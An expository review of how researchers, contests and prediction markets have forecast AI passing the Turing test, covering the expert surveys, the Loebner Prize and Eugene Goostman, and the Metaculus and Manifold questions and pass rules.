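In 2023, respondents put full automation of occupations 69 years after high-level machine intelligence, and the gap was over 60 years in all three surveys. But full automation should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence. Occupations are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation. The researchers put the two questions to different random groups, so individual respondents weren't contradicting themselves.

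Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason. The questions differed in other ways, and only the one about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the occupations question, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem further off. In the paper's preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggested that people thought of physical work when they read "occupations", or that they pictured employers adopting the machines, although the question told them not to.

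Under some of these explanations, respondents really expect the two events at different times, but none seems likely to account for a 69-year gap. Most of the gap probably comes from people making up an answer on the spot. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought a great deal about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive.

People also confuse the definitions when they repeat the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the 69-year gap as a framing effect, but describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out most professions as well as a typical person. That is Müller and Bostrom's definition, which is much easier to meet than Grace's, so a reader of the review would think the gap more reasonable than it is.

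A smaller change in wording also shifts the dates. Grace and her co-authors asked half of the respondents for the year in which a milestone would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and the other half for the chance that it would be feasible within a fixed number of years, such as 10 or 20. A person with a settled view should give matching answers to both. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040, and the second group's implied the same chance by about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

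A more recent panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, had a similar problem. It asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the "rapid" scenario for AI progress fitted best, and their average answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, had presented this as the probability of rapid progress by 2030. After a critic objected, the institute changed its report to match the question, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel.

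The AGI-09 researchers stated a confidence level and asked for a date, which tends to produce earlier answers. If they had asked for the chance of a machine passing by 2029 or 2039, their median could easily have been a decade or more later. So a difference of ten or twenty years between two surveys is, by itself, poor evidence that the respondents expected different things of machines. Comparing answers to an identically worded question over time is safer. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which probably reflects a change of mind, as ChatGPT came out between them. The 2023 survey's researchers also checked that the conferences they had added that year hadn't caused the change.

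### Songs, voices and telephone banking

Grace's surveys include a list of narrower milestones, 32 of them in 2016 and 39 in 2023. Some involve imitating people. These are the dates by which respondents gave an even chance, in the 2016 and 2022 surveys:

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phone banking as good as a human operator's | 2022 | 2027 |
| High-school history essay that earns high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 2023 | 2025 |
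| Reading aloud so that an expert listener can't tell the recording from a voice actor's | 2026 | 2027 |
| A new song that experienced listeners can't tell from a particular artist's | 2026 | 2027 |

In 2023 the respondents gave the song an even chance by 2028. The survey's example of an artist was Taylor Swift.

The voice and song milestones are the closest to a Turing test, with a listener in place of the judge. The researchers didn't say how many listeners there should be, how many songs they should hear, or what share of the listeners the machine must fool to pass, so respondents could imagine whatever test they liked.

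Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts. Both judged that no machine had yet met the phone, voice and song milestones. Levermore judged in February 2023 that machines couldn't meet the essay-writing milestone either, but Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* that June, counted it as achieved in 2023.

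These verdicts are now old, since speech and music generators have improved a great deal since 2023. The researchers defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task in less than a year if it chose to. On that definition, the voice and song milestones have probably been met, close to the 2026 date that the 2016 respondents gave, though confirming this would require a blind test with expert listeners. Phone banking is harder to judge, because the machine has to handle many one-off requests "without annoying customers more than humans", and human operators also annoy customers.

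### Grading the forecasts

Alexander first checked all 32 milestones from 2016, and the researchers' forecasts looked very accurate. Six milestones came earlier than expected and six later, so the forecasts were not consistently too early or too late. Only one outcome fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would by then beat the best human players at Angry Birds, and it hadn't.

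The 2022 survey used the same questions and did much worse. Alexander found that nine milestones had arrived earlier than respondents expected and none on time or later. Respondents gave 2027 for playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, although a program called Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019. They might have thought that a question about something already achieved must involve a hidden difficulty. But they had also put five more milestones four to ten years away, and ChatGPT met them when it was released about three months after the survey closed. The order in which respondents expected machines to manage the tasks had almost no relationship to the actual order.

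Alexander thinks people choose a distance from the present that sounds right, and that the 2016 group happened to choose at a lucky time. He cites Platt's Law, the observation that predictions of human-level AI are always about thirty years away. The researchers followed it only partly. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical expected date for a milestone moved back by three years, half the six years the law implies. The AGI-09 median for the Turing test fits the law well, since 2040 was 31 years away. Kurzweil's 2029 was exactly 30 years away when he published it in 1999, but he has kept the same date ever since, so he hasn't kept a fixed distance from the present.

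Levermore graded only the 2016 forecasts and was more favourable. He used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored about 0.26 if they had put every date 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if they had put every date 1.5 times closer. When Levermore swapped the dates among the milestones at random, the score was 0.31, which suggests that the researchers had some idea of which abilities would come first.

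A score of 0.21 isn't much better than 0.25, and Levermore himself pointed out weaknesses in the method. When a date fell between two of the researchers' probabilities, he used the lower one, so a milestone with a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten counted as 10% after five and a half. His verdicts were partly subjective, and he counted only what labs had shown in public, although the question was what they could have done.

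Alexander's verdicts are also inconsistent. His table for the 2016 survey lists transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video as achieved, but his table for the 2022 survey lists both as not achieved. If he had counted them in the second table, eleven milestones would have come early instead of nine, making the 2022 respondents look even worse. As Levermore noted, people who are good at predicting when machines will master narrow tasks a few years ahead may not be good at predicting human-level intelligence decades ahead.

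Both gradings are also out of date. Nine of the milestones that Alexander marked as unmet had 2026 as their expected date in the 2016 survey, so a new grading would have far more evidence. The dates for mathematics were much later, and experts disagreed widely about them. In 2023 the researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. According to the 2026 review, a quarter of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025 gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%.

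Forecasters do better when they predict a score on a published benchmark a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared forecasts with results on five benchmarks of AI research skills and found that the median forecast was mostly right. Benchmark scores are also much less open to dispute than Turing test results.

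## Public contests and their pass rules

For more than twenty years, the best-known attempts to stage a Turing test were public contests. Hugh Loebner, a New York theatre-equipment manufacturer, founded the longest-running one, the Loebner Prize, which ran from 1991 to 2019. Judges at these contests questioned actual programs and people, so the results are better evidence than guesses about what judges would do. But most contests had ten judges or fewer, and the organisers had aims besides running a good test. Loebner, for instance, insisted that somebody win a prize every year.

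### The first Loebner Prize

The first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. The Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber, one of the referees, described how it worked in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). The philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired the organising committee, whose members included Joseph Weizenbaum, the author of ELIZA. The committee spent almost two years planning and realised early on that no program had any chance in an unrestricted test, so it added two rules.

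One rule limited each conversation to a single topic, which the program's author or the human witness chose in advance. The other told judges to talk naturally, as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". Dennett himself had written in 1985 that restricting judges' questions often leads people to drastically overestimate programs. The committee recruited the judges and witnesses through a newspaper job advertisement and chose people with no special knowledge of computer science.

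Each judge ranked all the participants from least to most human-like, and the program with the best average rank won $1,500. The judges also drew a line through their rankings to separate the participants they thought were computers from those they thought were people. The line didn't affect the prize, but it showed which programs had fooled which judges.

The committee had planned for six programs and four human witnesses. Two of the witnesses had to drop out because their computers wouldn't connect, and the contest started almost two hours late. To meet the reporters' deadlines, the committee cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven.

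Five of the ten judges took Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", for a human. A program that talked about troubled relationships fooled two judges, and a program imitating a seven-year-old fooled one. Three judges took Cynthia Clay, a human who was discussing Shakespeare, for a computer, although the contest's director, Robert Epstein, counted only two. At least one of these judges thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

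By Shieber's count, the judges were wrong in 8 of 60 verdicts on programs and 3 of 20 verdicts on people, so they misjudged both at about the same rate. On average, they still ranked both people above all six programs.

The programs were crude, and many reacted to keywords or repeated the judge's words with the pronouns swapped, as ELIZA had done. But newspapers ran headlines such as "Computer fools half of human panel", and Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test until Dennett threatened to sue.

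### PARRY and the excuse of character

Shieber thought Weintraub had won by cleverly choosing whimsical conversation as his topic. It is a style more than a subject, so the program could talk nonsense and still be on topic. Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and then asking the same question several times, but the rules forbade both.

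Shieber called this trick "parry's finesse", after PARRY, a program that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wrote to imitate a paranoid patient. In 1972, Colby and his colleagues gave psychiatrists transcripts of typed conversations with PARRY and with real paranoid patients, and asked them to pick out the program. The psychiatrists did no better than chance. But real paranoid patients often give unresponsive or irrelevant answers, so the program's failures looked like symptoms. Weizenbaum replied with a parody, a model of infantile autism that never responded at all and would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

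Psychiatrists did no better than guessing at telling PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient, from real patients, so it would have passed even a strict rule based on that standard. However, they worked from transcripts and couldn't ask questions of their own. A pass rule also needs to say whom the machine may pretend to be, because some people are much easier to imitate than others.

### Shieber's objections and the organisers' replies

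Shieber argued that the contest's design prevented any useful outcome. Turing's argument depends on the judge being free to ask about anything, so fooling judges who have to stay on one topic is not evidence of intelligence. Limiting the topic also does not make the task much easier, because a program still has to understand ordinary language. Shieber compared this to designing a calculating machine that multiplies only even numbers, which would be no easier to build.

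The rules were also hard to apply. The referees considered allowing any question a judge might ask a stranger on an aeroplane. If the topic was Washington, DC, a judge could ask whether the city had any zoos but not whether it was bigger than a breadbasket. Questions about marmosets in the zoo were much less clear. During the contest, a judge asked Clay why people called Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson", and the referees were unsure whether this was a question about Shakespeare.

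Shieber's broader objection was that a technology prize works only when the goal is just out of reach. The Kremer prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1959, had a winner by 1977 because the science was already well understood. If someone had offered a yearly prize for the highest human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time, the first winner would have put springs on his shoes, and his rivals would have spent the next year building bigger springs.

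Shieber had pointed out that the judges knew at least two participants were human. With only two human witnesses left, any judge who called a witness a computer also had to call a program human. Epstein defended the results, replying that this could have forced at most two of the mistakes. He also noted that three of the five judges who took Weintraub's program for a human had ranked it above at least one witness. Having to call two participants human can't explain that ranking, though Weintraub's choice of topic can.

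Loebner answered the argument about springs in *why a loebner prize*. He said his main purpose was to develop the test itself, which people had discussed for decades without trying it. A guaranteed yearly prize would give entrants time to work on long-term ideas, since there would always be another contest. He also thought that trying to fly with springs might have advanced the study of stress and strain, and made the mail coach to Vienna that Mozart complained about in 1781 more comfortable.

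Loebner was right that people would learn something from running the test. The 1991 contest showed that a crude program can fool half of a panel of untrained judges in short, polite conversations. But he also expected the contest to advance AI and to measure progress from year to year, and Shieber was closer to the truth on both points. The developer of the entry Arckon wrote in *turing test 2017 results* (2017) that all four of that year's finalists still relied mainly on responses triggered by keywords. Scores also weren't comparable between years: the selection questions were harder in 2017 than in 2016, and the top score fell from 90% to 67%.

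### The silver medal

In 1991, the organisers of Loebner's contest said they were "confident that within 10 to 20 years" a system would pass, meaning by 2011. The rules became much stricter over that time. In a 2003 letter to Salon, Loebner noted that the "horrible rule" restricting conversations was gone and asked critics how his contest now differed from the exercise Turing had described.

Loebner posted the rules in *Loebner Prize 2006 $2000 and a Bronze Medal* (2005). The best program each year won a bronze medal, even if it performed poorly. Each of four judges would question all four finalists for 27 minutes each, alongside a different human witness each time. The judge would then divide 100 points between the program and the witness according to how human each seemed, and could not divide them evenly. A program would win a silver medal and $25,000 if at least two of the four judges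 gave it more points than the witness.

The format was much the same in 2018, with four judges, four programs, four human witnesses and 25 minutes per round. According to BBC News' *The hobbyists competing to make AI human*, a program wins the silver medal by fooling at least half the judges. But a judge at the 2014 contest, writing in Canterbury Christ Church University's *Who's there?*, said a program had to convince three of the four. A perfect imitator would fool at least two of four judges 69% of the time and at least three 31% of the time.

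A weak program also has a fair chance of passing the two-judge rule by luck. If the judges' verdicts are independent, a program with a win rate of 20% will fool at least two of the four about 18% of the time. Twenty such finalists over five contests would be expected to win three or four silver medals. No program ever won one, which suggests that the finalists' win rates were well below 20%.

The details of individual contests point the same way. In 2011, the last year of the organisers' forecast, no finalist fooled any judge, according to University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011). Four schoolboys also judged the programs in shorter, ten-minute rounds and identified the machine every time. The two panels disagreed about which programs seemed most human, as their average rankings show (lower is better):

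| Program | Adult judges | School judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rosette | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| Zoe | 2.25 | 2 |
| ChipVivant | 3 | 2.75 |
| Tutor | 3.25 | 2 |

Rosette won the adults' contest but came last in the schoolboys' one. This suggests that four judges are too few to determine which program is best, let alone how close it is to passing.

BBC News reported that winning programs typically scored about 30 out of 100. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won every year from 2016 to 2019, said it was usually clear after the first few questions which participant was the bot. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) lists the answers that 11 programs gave to 20 set questions. Asked for the third angle of a triangle with angles of 90 and 30 degrees, Mitsuku replied that Earth is the third planet. Asked what you hold when you shake hands, it said it thought about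 computer programming a lot. It still scored 25 out of 40, the second-highest total.

Mitsuku's 2017 win was even less informative. Arckon's developer wrote that two of the four finalists didn't respond for half of the final because of last-minute interface changes, and called the result almost a win by forfeit.

### How the contest ended

Loebner died in December 2016, and his funding ended. The AISB, a British society for AI research, had taken over the contest in 2014 and held it at Bletchley Park, where Turing had worked as a codebreaker during the war. In *Loebner Prize 2019 (unofficial announcement from organiser)* (2019), the organiser called the old format "unsustainable". Few members of the public saw the contest at Bletchley Park, so the AISB couldn't attract sponsors.

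The 2019 Loebner Prize, the last one held, was part of a public exhibition at Swansea University, where visitors judged the chatbots and there were no human witnesses. Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019) reports that the exhibition had 17 chatbots and more than 300 visitors. Language models became good at conversation soon afterwards, so models like GPT-4.5 never competed for the prize, but some forecasting questions still use its silver-medal rule.

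### Eugene Goostman

The University of Reading hosted the 2008 Loebner Prize, where conversations in the final lasted five minutes. According to TechNewsWorld, a program had to convince 30% of the judges to pass the Turing test and 50% to win the silver medal, so a program could pass the test without winning the medal. The best program, Elbot, convinced 25%.

In June 2014, the University of Reading ran an event at the Royal Society in London with five-minute conversations and a 30% pass mark. Ten of the thirty judges (33%) mistook Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, for a human. Kevin Warwick, who organised the event, called this the first pass. He argued that earlier claims didn't count because their organisers had fixed the topics or questions beforehand, whereas his judges could ask about anything.

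Robby Garner, who won the Loebner Prize in 1998 and 1999, also defended the event in a reply to the 2019 announcement. He thought the Loebner organisers had spoiled their contest by choosing experts and journalists as judges, while Reading had used a large enough pool of ordinary people. His program JFRED fooled just over 20% of the judges in 2014. An earlier program had fooled two judges in 1998 and one in 1999, and he asked whether his programs had improved or the judges had become more typical.

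Garner had a point about the judges, since Turing didn't want them to be experts on machines. Two of the four Loebner judges in 2014 were computer scientists, and the 2011 panel included a professor of AI. But a program's percentage depends heavily on who the judges are, so a pass rule that gives only a percentage lets whoever picks the panel set much of the difficulty.

Critics objected to the 30% mark and to the character. Joseph Bonneau, a fellow at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, told Knibbs that the organisers should have required 50% instead of borrowing a figure from Turing's forecast. He also said that a program could pass just as easily by posing as an infant, or as someone who spoke only Bengali to judges who spoke only English. He thought a machine should have to imitate a literate adult with no language barrier. Critics had raised the same objection to PARRY,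 whose excuse was paranoia rather than youth and poor English.

The result was also close. Goostman needed to fool more than 30% of the judges, so it would have failed if one fewer had taken it for a human. A program that fools judges 25% of the time, as Elbot did in 2008, has about a one-in-five chance of fooling at least ten out of 30. If five such programs enter, the chance that at least one does so is about two in three.

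Goostman had done badly in a different format in 2011, in the selection round for the Loebner Prize at Exeter. An audience of 12 staff and students voted for the most human-like answers to 20 set questions, and Goostman received 7% of the votes and came eighth of nine. The program may have improved over the next three years. But its persona as a young foreigner was a poor excuse for a wrong answer to "Which is larger, an ant or an anteater?", and it couldn't distract the Exeter audience by changing the subject.

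## Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Unlike surveys, which record what people think on one occasion, forecasting websites keep a question open for years, let people change their answers, and publish the resolution criteria next to the forecast. Metaculus and Manifold both have several questions about Turing tests, and some of the forecasts have moved by decades in a few years.

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, which it combines into one community forecast. Participants give a probability or, for a question about a date, a spread of probabilities over the coming years. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the site also scores participants on their accuracy, which gives them a reason to return and update their forecasts when there is news. For dates, Metaculus publishes the median and the range that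 contains the middle half of the probability.

Manifold is a prediction market where people trade with play money called mana (Ṁ). A "yes" share pays Ṁ1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of Ṁ0.60 implies a 60% chance. Someone who thinks the chance is 80% will buy, which pushes the price up. Manifold says its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. It can check this only on settled questions, and the questions about demanding Turing tests are still open.

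### Questions that use the Loebner silver medal

In the Loebner Prize, a program could win the silver medal by fooling half the judges, and Metaculus used that standard in several questions. On *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, 791 forecasters gave a 60% chance, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from 40% to 75%. By December 2024, Metaculus had stopped taking forecasts on the question but had not resolved it. The 60% therefore predates Jones and Bergen's March 2025 report on GPT-4.5's five-minute games.

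Another question was when a program would win the silver medal itself. Metaculus ruled it ambiguous in October 2021, closing it without an answer because it couldn't apply the criteria. The contest had ended two years earlier, so no program could win the medal.

A much more popular question is about when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. The system must do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the silver-medal type
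- score at least 600 on the maths section of the SAT
- do well on the Winograd Challenge, a set of language-comprehension problems
- explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a difficult video game.

A single system has to do all four, so a developer can't combine four separate programs. The Turing test is probably the hardest part, because judges can keep pressing on any weakness they find, whereas an exam is the same for everyone.

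### The stronger question

Metaculus also has a question about the first "general" AI system, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its criteria in full. The system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio, and the judges choose difficult questions that favour humans. It must also be able to control a robot well enough to build a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions, score highly on an exam covering many academic subjects, and correctly answer at least 90% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt.

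Somebody can settle the question by demonstrating a system that does everything the question requires. The system's developers can also settle it with a "confident credible statement" that the system could do so, or a committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses can decide by majority vote. A company could therefore settle the question without holding a Turing test, which the rules of Kurzweil and Kapor's wager require.

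The date also depends on the robotics condition. *Forecasting AGI*, a 2025 comparison of AGI forecasts by Forecasting AI Futures, judged that this condition would probably take longest to meet. If so, the forecast is mostly about when a machine will be able to build a model car, and it gives only a latest date for passing the two-hour test.

The table shows the median forecast for both questions. The figures for 2020, early 2022 and 2023 come from The Decoder, and the 2021 figure comes from *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. The October 2022 figures come from Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute. The rest come from Metaculus, including its page for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

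| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| February 2021 | 2036 | – |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The early figures for weakly general AI came from about 20 people, and 747 had taken part by 2023, so some of the shift in the forecast reflects who was answering. The forecasters were also very uncertain at first, giving a 10% chance in February 2021 that it would arrive within a few years and another 10% chance that it would take more than a century.

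Most of the movement in 2022 and 2023 probably reflects a real change in forecasters' views of language models. Both medians had shifted to dates more than ten years earlier by October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and they shifted again by the time GPT-4 had been released.

Since 2023, the forecast date for general AI has stayed between April 2030 and October 2031, so the time remaining has steadily shrunk, as it should if the forecasters were roughly right. The forecast date for weakly general AI, however, arrived in January 2026 with the question still open, and in June 2026 the median was again two years away.

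Language models could score 600 on the SAT's maths section by 2023, so forecasters who expected 2026 were right that this condition would be met by then. The Loebner-type test, however, requires somebody to organise a substitute for the contest. In October 2026, when about 1,800 people had taken part, the middle half of Metaculus's probability ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. That puts about a one-in-four chance on a date that had already passed or was just about to. At least some forecasters seem to have thought that an existing machine might qualify and that only proof was missing.

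Metaculus has a third question of this type, on whether there will be "human–machine intelligence parity" before 2040. As Alexander described it in 2021, expert interviewers exchange text with a human scientist and a machine pretending to be one. The scientist and the machine both have internet access. If the interviewers can't tell which is which, the question resolves as yes. Forecasters gave this about a 60% chance in 2022 and a 96% chance by October 2025.

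### A slower crowd in 2022

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament for 169 people. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on shorter-term questions, and the rest were experts. One question was about a system that could reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. The criteria resemble those of Metaculus's stronger question, with the video game in place of the model car.

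Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster expected such a system in 2060 and the median expert in 2046. Metaculus forecasters at the time expected general AI in 2040, even though their definition required a robot. The superforecasters' definition was, if anything, easier to meet, so their date was 20 years later because the two groups disagreed about how fast machines would improve, not because of the wording.

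One team wrote that its members differed mainly in whether they projected from the last year or two of AI research or took a longer view. Forecasters who gave early dates pointed to the language models of the time and thought a machine might pass the Turing test within a decade. Others gave later dates because people had been making optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years, and some of them also doubted that adding computing power to existing methods would be enough.

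One argument for early dates was that Kurzweil and the Metaculus community expected them, so these forecasts aren't independent and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, and the superforecasters might well have moved their dates if it had closed later.

### Barnett's long, informed, adversarial test

Matthew Barnett, who wrote Metaculus's question about the Kurzweil–Kapor wager, wrote another in 2022 with some of the most detailed criteria on either site. It concerns the first time an AI passes a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, and Barnett defined each word:

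- A **Turing test** can have any format and use any medium, as long as the participants can use natural language.
- The test is **long** if the AI communicates with judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- It is **informed** if every judge and every human witness has an expert understanding of current AI and of how it fails.
- It is **adversarial** if the judges and witnesses all do their best to make the AI fail.
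- The AI **passes** if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the witnesses.

The Metaculus question resolves on the date someone publishes a credible document reporting a pass. Metaculus's administrators decide whether the test was well designed, and they try to exclude tests with cheating, conflicts of interest or participants who ignored the rules. Everyone in the test should understand that they fail together if the AI passes.

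The judges and witnesses make this test very hard, but its pass rule is surprisingly lenient. Suppose there are five witnesses and each judge names the participant most likely to be the machine. The AI passes if half of the judges name a witness, even if the other half name the AI. A judge who guessed would name the AI only one time in six, so the AI can pass even when judges do three times as well as guessing.

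The number of witnesses also affects the chance of a pass. With one witness, the AI has to seem more human than that person to half the judges, and a perfect imitator would have a 50% chance of doing so with each judge. With five witnesses, its chance of outranking at least one of them would be about 83%. An organiser who wanted a pass could make one a good deal more likely by inviting more witnesses.

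The wording "two consecutive hours with 'judges'" is also ambiguous. Barnett presumably meant two hours with each judge, but an organiser could claim that twelve ten-minute conversations in a row met the requirement. The administrators would have to reject that as bad design.

By October 2025, 175 people had made forecasts on this question, and the median date was 10 May 2029. The middle half of the probability ran from November 2026 to October 2033. A month earlier, the median had been 11 April 2029.

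Metaculus forecasters gave an 85% chance that a machine would pass the test in the Kurzweil–Kapor wager before 2030. The published range for Barnett's test implies only about a 54% chance by then. Barnett's expert judges are harder to fool, which could explain some of the difference. But his pass rule is easier than the wager's, which requires the computer to rank at least as high as two of the three witnesses. Perhaps more importantly, only the wager's test has an organization committed to running it, the Long Now Foundation. Different people also answered the two questions, and three times as many forecast the wager.

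### Samotsvety's variant

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record on short-term questions about geopolitics and technology, adapted a Metaculus question for its forecast of AGI. Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a human in the top 5% for general and specific knowledge who has access to experts. At least half the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least a third of the witnesses.

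Turing and Kurzweil worried that a machine would give itself away by knowing too much. Choosing a witness who can consult experts removes part of this problem, because the witness can also give expert answers and the machine has less need to hide its knowledge. But the machine has to be good enough to match those answers.

Eight members gave forecasts in January 2023. The probabilities they gave for AGI by 2030 ranged from 20% to 40% and averaged 31%. The average rose to 63% for 2050 and 81% for 2100. The years by which they thought AGI was as likely as not ranged from 2034 to 2060. The group published the average, 2041, and the median was 2038.

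Samotsvety told its members to interpret the definition "in spirit" and not to worry about awkward cases, such as judges still being able to expose an AI long after it had become extremely capable and valuable. This was sensible if the aim was to forecast powerful AI, but it means the 31% isn't a forecast for any particular test. A member who thought a machine could do almost any job by 2030 and still fail the Turing test might or might not have counted that as AGI.

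A commenter on Samotsvety's post objected that people might still be able to identify an AI long after it had transformed the economy, and that an AI that passed the test might have little economic effect if regulation or cost kept companies from using it. The commenter wanted forecasts of economic growth instead, since anyone can check those each year.

### Two crowds on one bet

The Kurzweil–Kapor wager allows a direct comparison between Metaculus and Manifold, because both had a question about the same event. Metaculus's 85% came from 524 forecasters in September 2025, and the figure was the same a month later. Manifold's prices were much lower:

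| Manifold market | Date | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main market on the wager's test | April 2025 | 58% |
| Main market on the wager's test | later reading, 2025 | 52% |
| Separate market on Kurzweil winning | July 2025 | 60% |
| Main market on the wager's test | June 2026 | 54% |

The 52% appears beside Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, and the June 2026 figure comes from Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a listing of markets. By then the main market had 985 traders and Ṁ744,000 in trades, so the low price didn't come from only a few people. The separate market had only 63 traders.

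Both sites refer to the same written wager, so differences in their rules can't explain much of the gap of 25 to 33 points. The gap persisted partly because nobody had much to gain by closing it. A Manifold trader who trusted Metaculus's 85% could have bought at 58% in April 2025 and expected a profit of about 47%, but would have had to wait until the end of 2029. That is a little over 8% a year in mana, Manifold's play money, which the trader could instead have put into markets that settle in weeks.

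The long wait also discourages traders who think the price is too high, so it doesn't explain why Manifold was lower than Metaculus. The traders' comments suggest a better reason: many doubted whether the wager's test would take place at all, and whether the companies that make the best models would let those models lie to a judge. Metaculus forecasters could have considered this too, but at 85% they can't have given it much weight.

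### The market that went from 2031 to 2046

The countdown clock on Manifold's AI page takes its date from the market *AGI When?*, which resolves to the year in which an AI exists that could pass a "high quality," adversarial Turing test. Its criteria are labeled a draft and refer to Barnett's question and the Kurzweil–Kapor wager, which have different judges and pass rules. About 1,100 people have traded in the market.

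The headline gives an "expected" year, and it has moved a great deal:

| Date | Expected year |
| --- | --- |
| Late 2024 | 2032 |
| Early 2025 | 2027, then 2029 |
| April 2025 | 2031 |
| May 2025 | 2034 |
| March 2026 | 2036 and 2038 on the same day |

The headline also reached 2046 at one point, probably before March 2026. A copy of Manifold's page saved in May 2026 shows this figure, but its newest comments are older than those beside the March figures. The forecast moved later after April 2025, while language models were improving quickly, but it jumped around rather than moving steadily from 2031 to 2046.

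The headline is also a poor summary of what traders think. According to its description, the market is meant to find the community's median prediction, but the headline year is an average of the possible years, weighted by price. When the headline was 2031, one trader added up the prices for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%, so the median was 2029 or earlier. The average was later because some of the money was on distant years. The last answer, 2049, also covers every later year and, in effect, "never".

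Because of that last answer, a few trades can move the headline a lot. Moving 15 percentage points of probability from 2029 to 2049 makes the headline three years later. The headline changed by that much between April and May 2025, when the total amount traded rose only from about Ṁ970,000 to Ṁ980,000. The total was about Ṁ1.1 million both when the headline was 2036 and when it was 2046, so less than Ṁ100,000 of trading separated the two.

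Traders knew about this problem. An early commenter on Manifold complained that one player could swing the market if nobody was ready to push it back, and pointed out that 2043 cost three times as much as 2042 or 2044. No sensible view of AI would make 2043 three times as likely as either year.

The 2046 headline is also inconsistent with prices in another Manifold market. The latest possible answer is 2049, so an average of 2046 implies a chance of at most 15 or 20% of a pass by the end of 2029. But traders gave the wager's test a 52% to 60% chance of being passed by then in every reading from April 2025 to June 2026. A pass in the wager would count as a pass in a high-quality test, so the chance in the 2046 market should be at least as high as in the wager market. A trader could have profited by buying the early years in the 2046 market and betting against Kurzweil in the other.

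The 2046 figure is weak evidence that anyone expected machines to take another twenty years. Prices in the wager market are more consistent, and they hardly moved over the same period, which is a little surprising given how much the models improved.

### Why traders doubted that a machine would pass

The strongest reason traders gave for late dates was that nobody might run the test, rather than any limit on what machines can do. In early 2026 a trader on Manifold sold a stake in the high-quality market, calling it fundamentally flawed because somebody has to bother to run the test. Another trader didn't think any tests were planned and guessed that the most likely way to settle these markets was for Kurzweil or Kapor to concede. Someone replied that the Long Now Foundation seemed committed to a test in 2029.

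Strictly, the high-quality market requires only an AI that is "capable of passing" a test, so no test has to take place. But it's hard to see how anyone would settle the question without one, unless machines became so good that nobody disputed it.

The trader who sold also expected AI companies to train their best models not to seem human, which would delay a pass for years until a less careful developer caught up. Others had made the same argument earlier. One wrote that a well-behaved AGI would be easy to detect because companies train models to behave better than people, not to imitate them, so a judge could look for answers that were too polite or too honest. Another trader concluded that Kurzweil should lose under a literal reading of the rules, since nobody would train an AI to lie as well as the test requires.

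The argument is weaker than these traders thought. GPT-4.5 was a public model, and it successfully posed as a person when prompted to adopt a persona. Anyone can also retrain a model whose parameters are public, so its developer doesn't have to cooperate with the test. Still, two hours gives an expert judge plenty of time to find subjects on which a model's training shows through the persona, and outsiders usually can't retrain the best models.

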